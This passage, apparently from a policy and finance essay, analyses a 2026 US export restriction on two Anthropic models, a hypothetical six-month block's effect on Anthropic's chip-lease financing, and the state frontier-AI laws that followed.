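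Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and compute for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models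 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that the government should block models only through an open, fair legal process based on technical facts. That argument is consistent with the framework. Under Anthropic's suggested limits, an agency would have needed a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department acted against one company and gave it little explanation.

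Officials could reply that such a process would be too slow if a model were already helping attackers. The framework allows temporary restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, and a court decides afterwards whether to uphold them. In June, however, the two sides disagreed about whether the model had done anything unusual, and a better procedure would not have settled that immediately.

News accounts of the restriction do not record how the vehicle's lenders reacted. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, writes that prospective shareholders had to consider that the government could switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. The analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that investors should have expected government intervention and that he expected more.

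The lenders had little opportunity to show alarm. They had already committed their money when the order arrived, and their notes were not yet trading, so there was no market price to fall. Anthropic also owed little or no rent on the racks in June, because few could have been delivered. The October financing is better evidence of how lenders viewed the risk. Four months after the restriction, lenders and investors agreed to provide $63 billion for Anthropic's next chips, with up to $19.5 billion of it outside Broadcom's protection. The possibility of another block evidently did not deter them, though it may have affected the price they asked.

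### What a longer block would do to the lease

Anthropic would presumably have to keep paying rent even if its models were blocked. Equipment leases that support this kind of borrowing usually require the tenant to pay regardless of what happens to its business, because the lenders depend on the rent. Epoch AI mentions no exception for government action.

The outcome could change if the lease let Anthropic suspend its rent when the government stopped it from selling a model, which would pass the loss to the vehicle. It could also change if the lease treated such a ban as a default, because the lenders could then demand the racks even while Anthropic was still paying. Neither clause appears in the public descriptions of the June lease. Anthropic filed a partly redacted chip lease with its registration statement, but that lease may cover the separate racks it rents from Broadcom.

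Suppose Anthropic's newest models are blocked for six months, with all the June racks in service, and Anthropic starts with its revenue from the third quarter of 2026. The blocked models bring in 60% of that revenue. Half of the affected business moves to Anthropic's older models and half goes elsewhere, so Anthropic loses 30% of its revenue. The $70.7 billion it owes for computing capacity over the year falls due evenly.

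| Over six months | No block | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $34.0 billion | $23.8 billion |
| Rent on the June racks | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Rent as a share of revenue | 12% | 17% |
| All payments due for computing capacity | $35.4 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Revenue minus those payments | −$1.4 billion | −$11.6 billion |

Anthropic could afford the $11.6 billion gap. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in late October, before the share sale, so the gap would use up about 9% of it. Even if Anthropic lost all its revenue for six months, the $35.4 billion of computing payments would take just over a quarter of that cash, though wages and other costs would add to this. Anthropic could also give SpaceX notice on the first day of the block, which would save $3.75 billion before it ended.

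The same block would have been harder for Anthropic to withstand in June. A 30% fall from its May revenue would have raised a full year's rent on the June racks from 17% of revenue to 25%. Anthropic also had much less money in reserve then than it has had since listing its shares.

The lenders' greater worry is that customers will not return after a block. In this scenario, customers who had been spending about $20 billion a year leave Anthropic. If half of them never return, it loses about $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion yearly rent on the June racks. Anthropic could soon replace that revenue if it were still growing by almost half each quarter. If growth had already stopped, the loss would last, and the rent would not fall.

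A block would also leave Anthropic with spare chips, because it would have fewer customers to serve. The framework would restrict deployment, not training, so Anthropic could use those chips to train its next model, and it would have a strong reason to do so because it would be paying for them anyway. A block intended to protect the public could therefore speed up the next model's development.

If Anthropic eventually defaulted, the junior lenders and the vehicle's owner would lose money first and Broadcom next. Their losses would depend on how many companies the government had blocked. If it blocked only Anthropic, customers would move to rivals, who might then want more chips. If it blocked every model with the same dangerous ability, demand for chips could fall across the industry just as the vehicle needed to sell its racks.

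Anthropic's framework makes a wider block more likely, because the agency would have to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard. This would help Anthropic keep its customers, since a rival could not go on selling an equally risky model. Anthropic would therefore be more likely to keep paying the lenders, but the racks would probably be worth less if it stopped paying.

### Policy since the essay

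Before the end of June, the federal government had limited releases by two developers without any new law. The second developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, first gave its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process for later releases. The government had therefore moved quickly towards the power Amodei wanted, but not towards the legal process he wanted to go with it.

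Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a technical definition of the models that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance which ones were affected. Even then, the department would be using export law, which deals with foreign access, so a model that was dangerous in the hands of Americans would need a different kind of rule.

States have enacted more of Amodei's proposal, mostly the parts about transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that followed the industry's existing practices passed. Anthropic supported three of the bills that passed, in California, New York and Illinois.

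The Illinois law comes closest to the framework. The governor signed it in July, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law with such a requirement. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in Anthropic's framework. The Paypers reports that the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, about what Anthropic would pay to rent the June racks for an hour.

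The new rules are taking effect more slowly than Anthropic is adding chips. By the time Illinois requires its first audits, Anthropic could have about six times the capacity that the June financing pays for, if Broadcom delivers what it plans for 2027.
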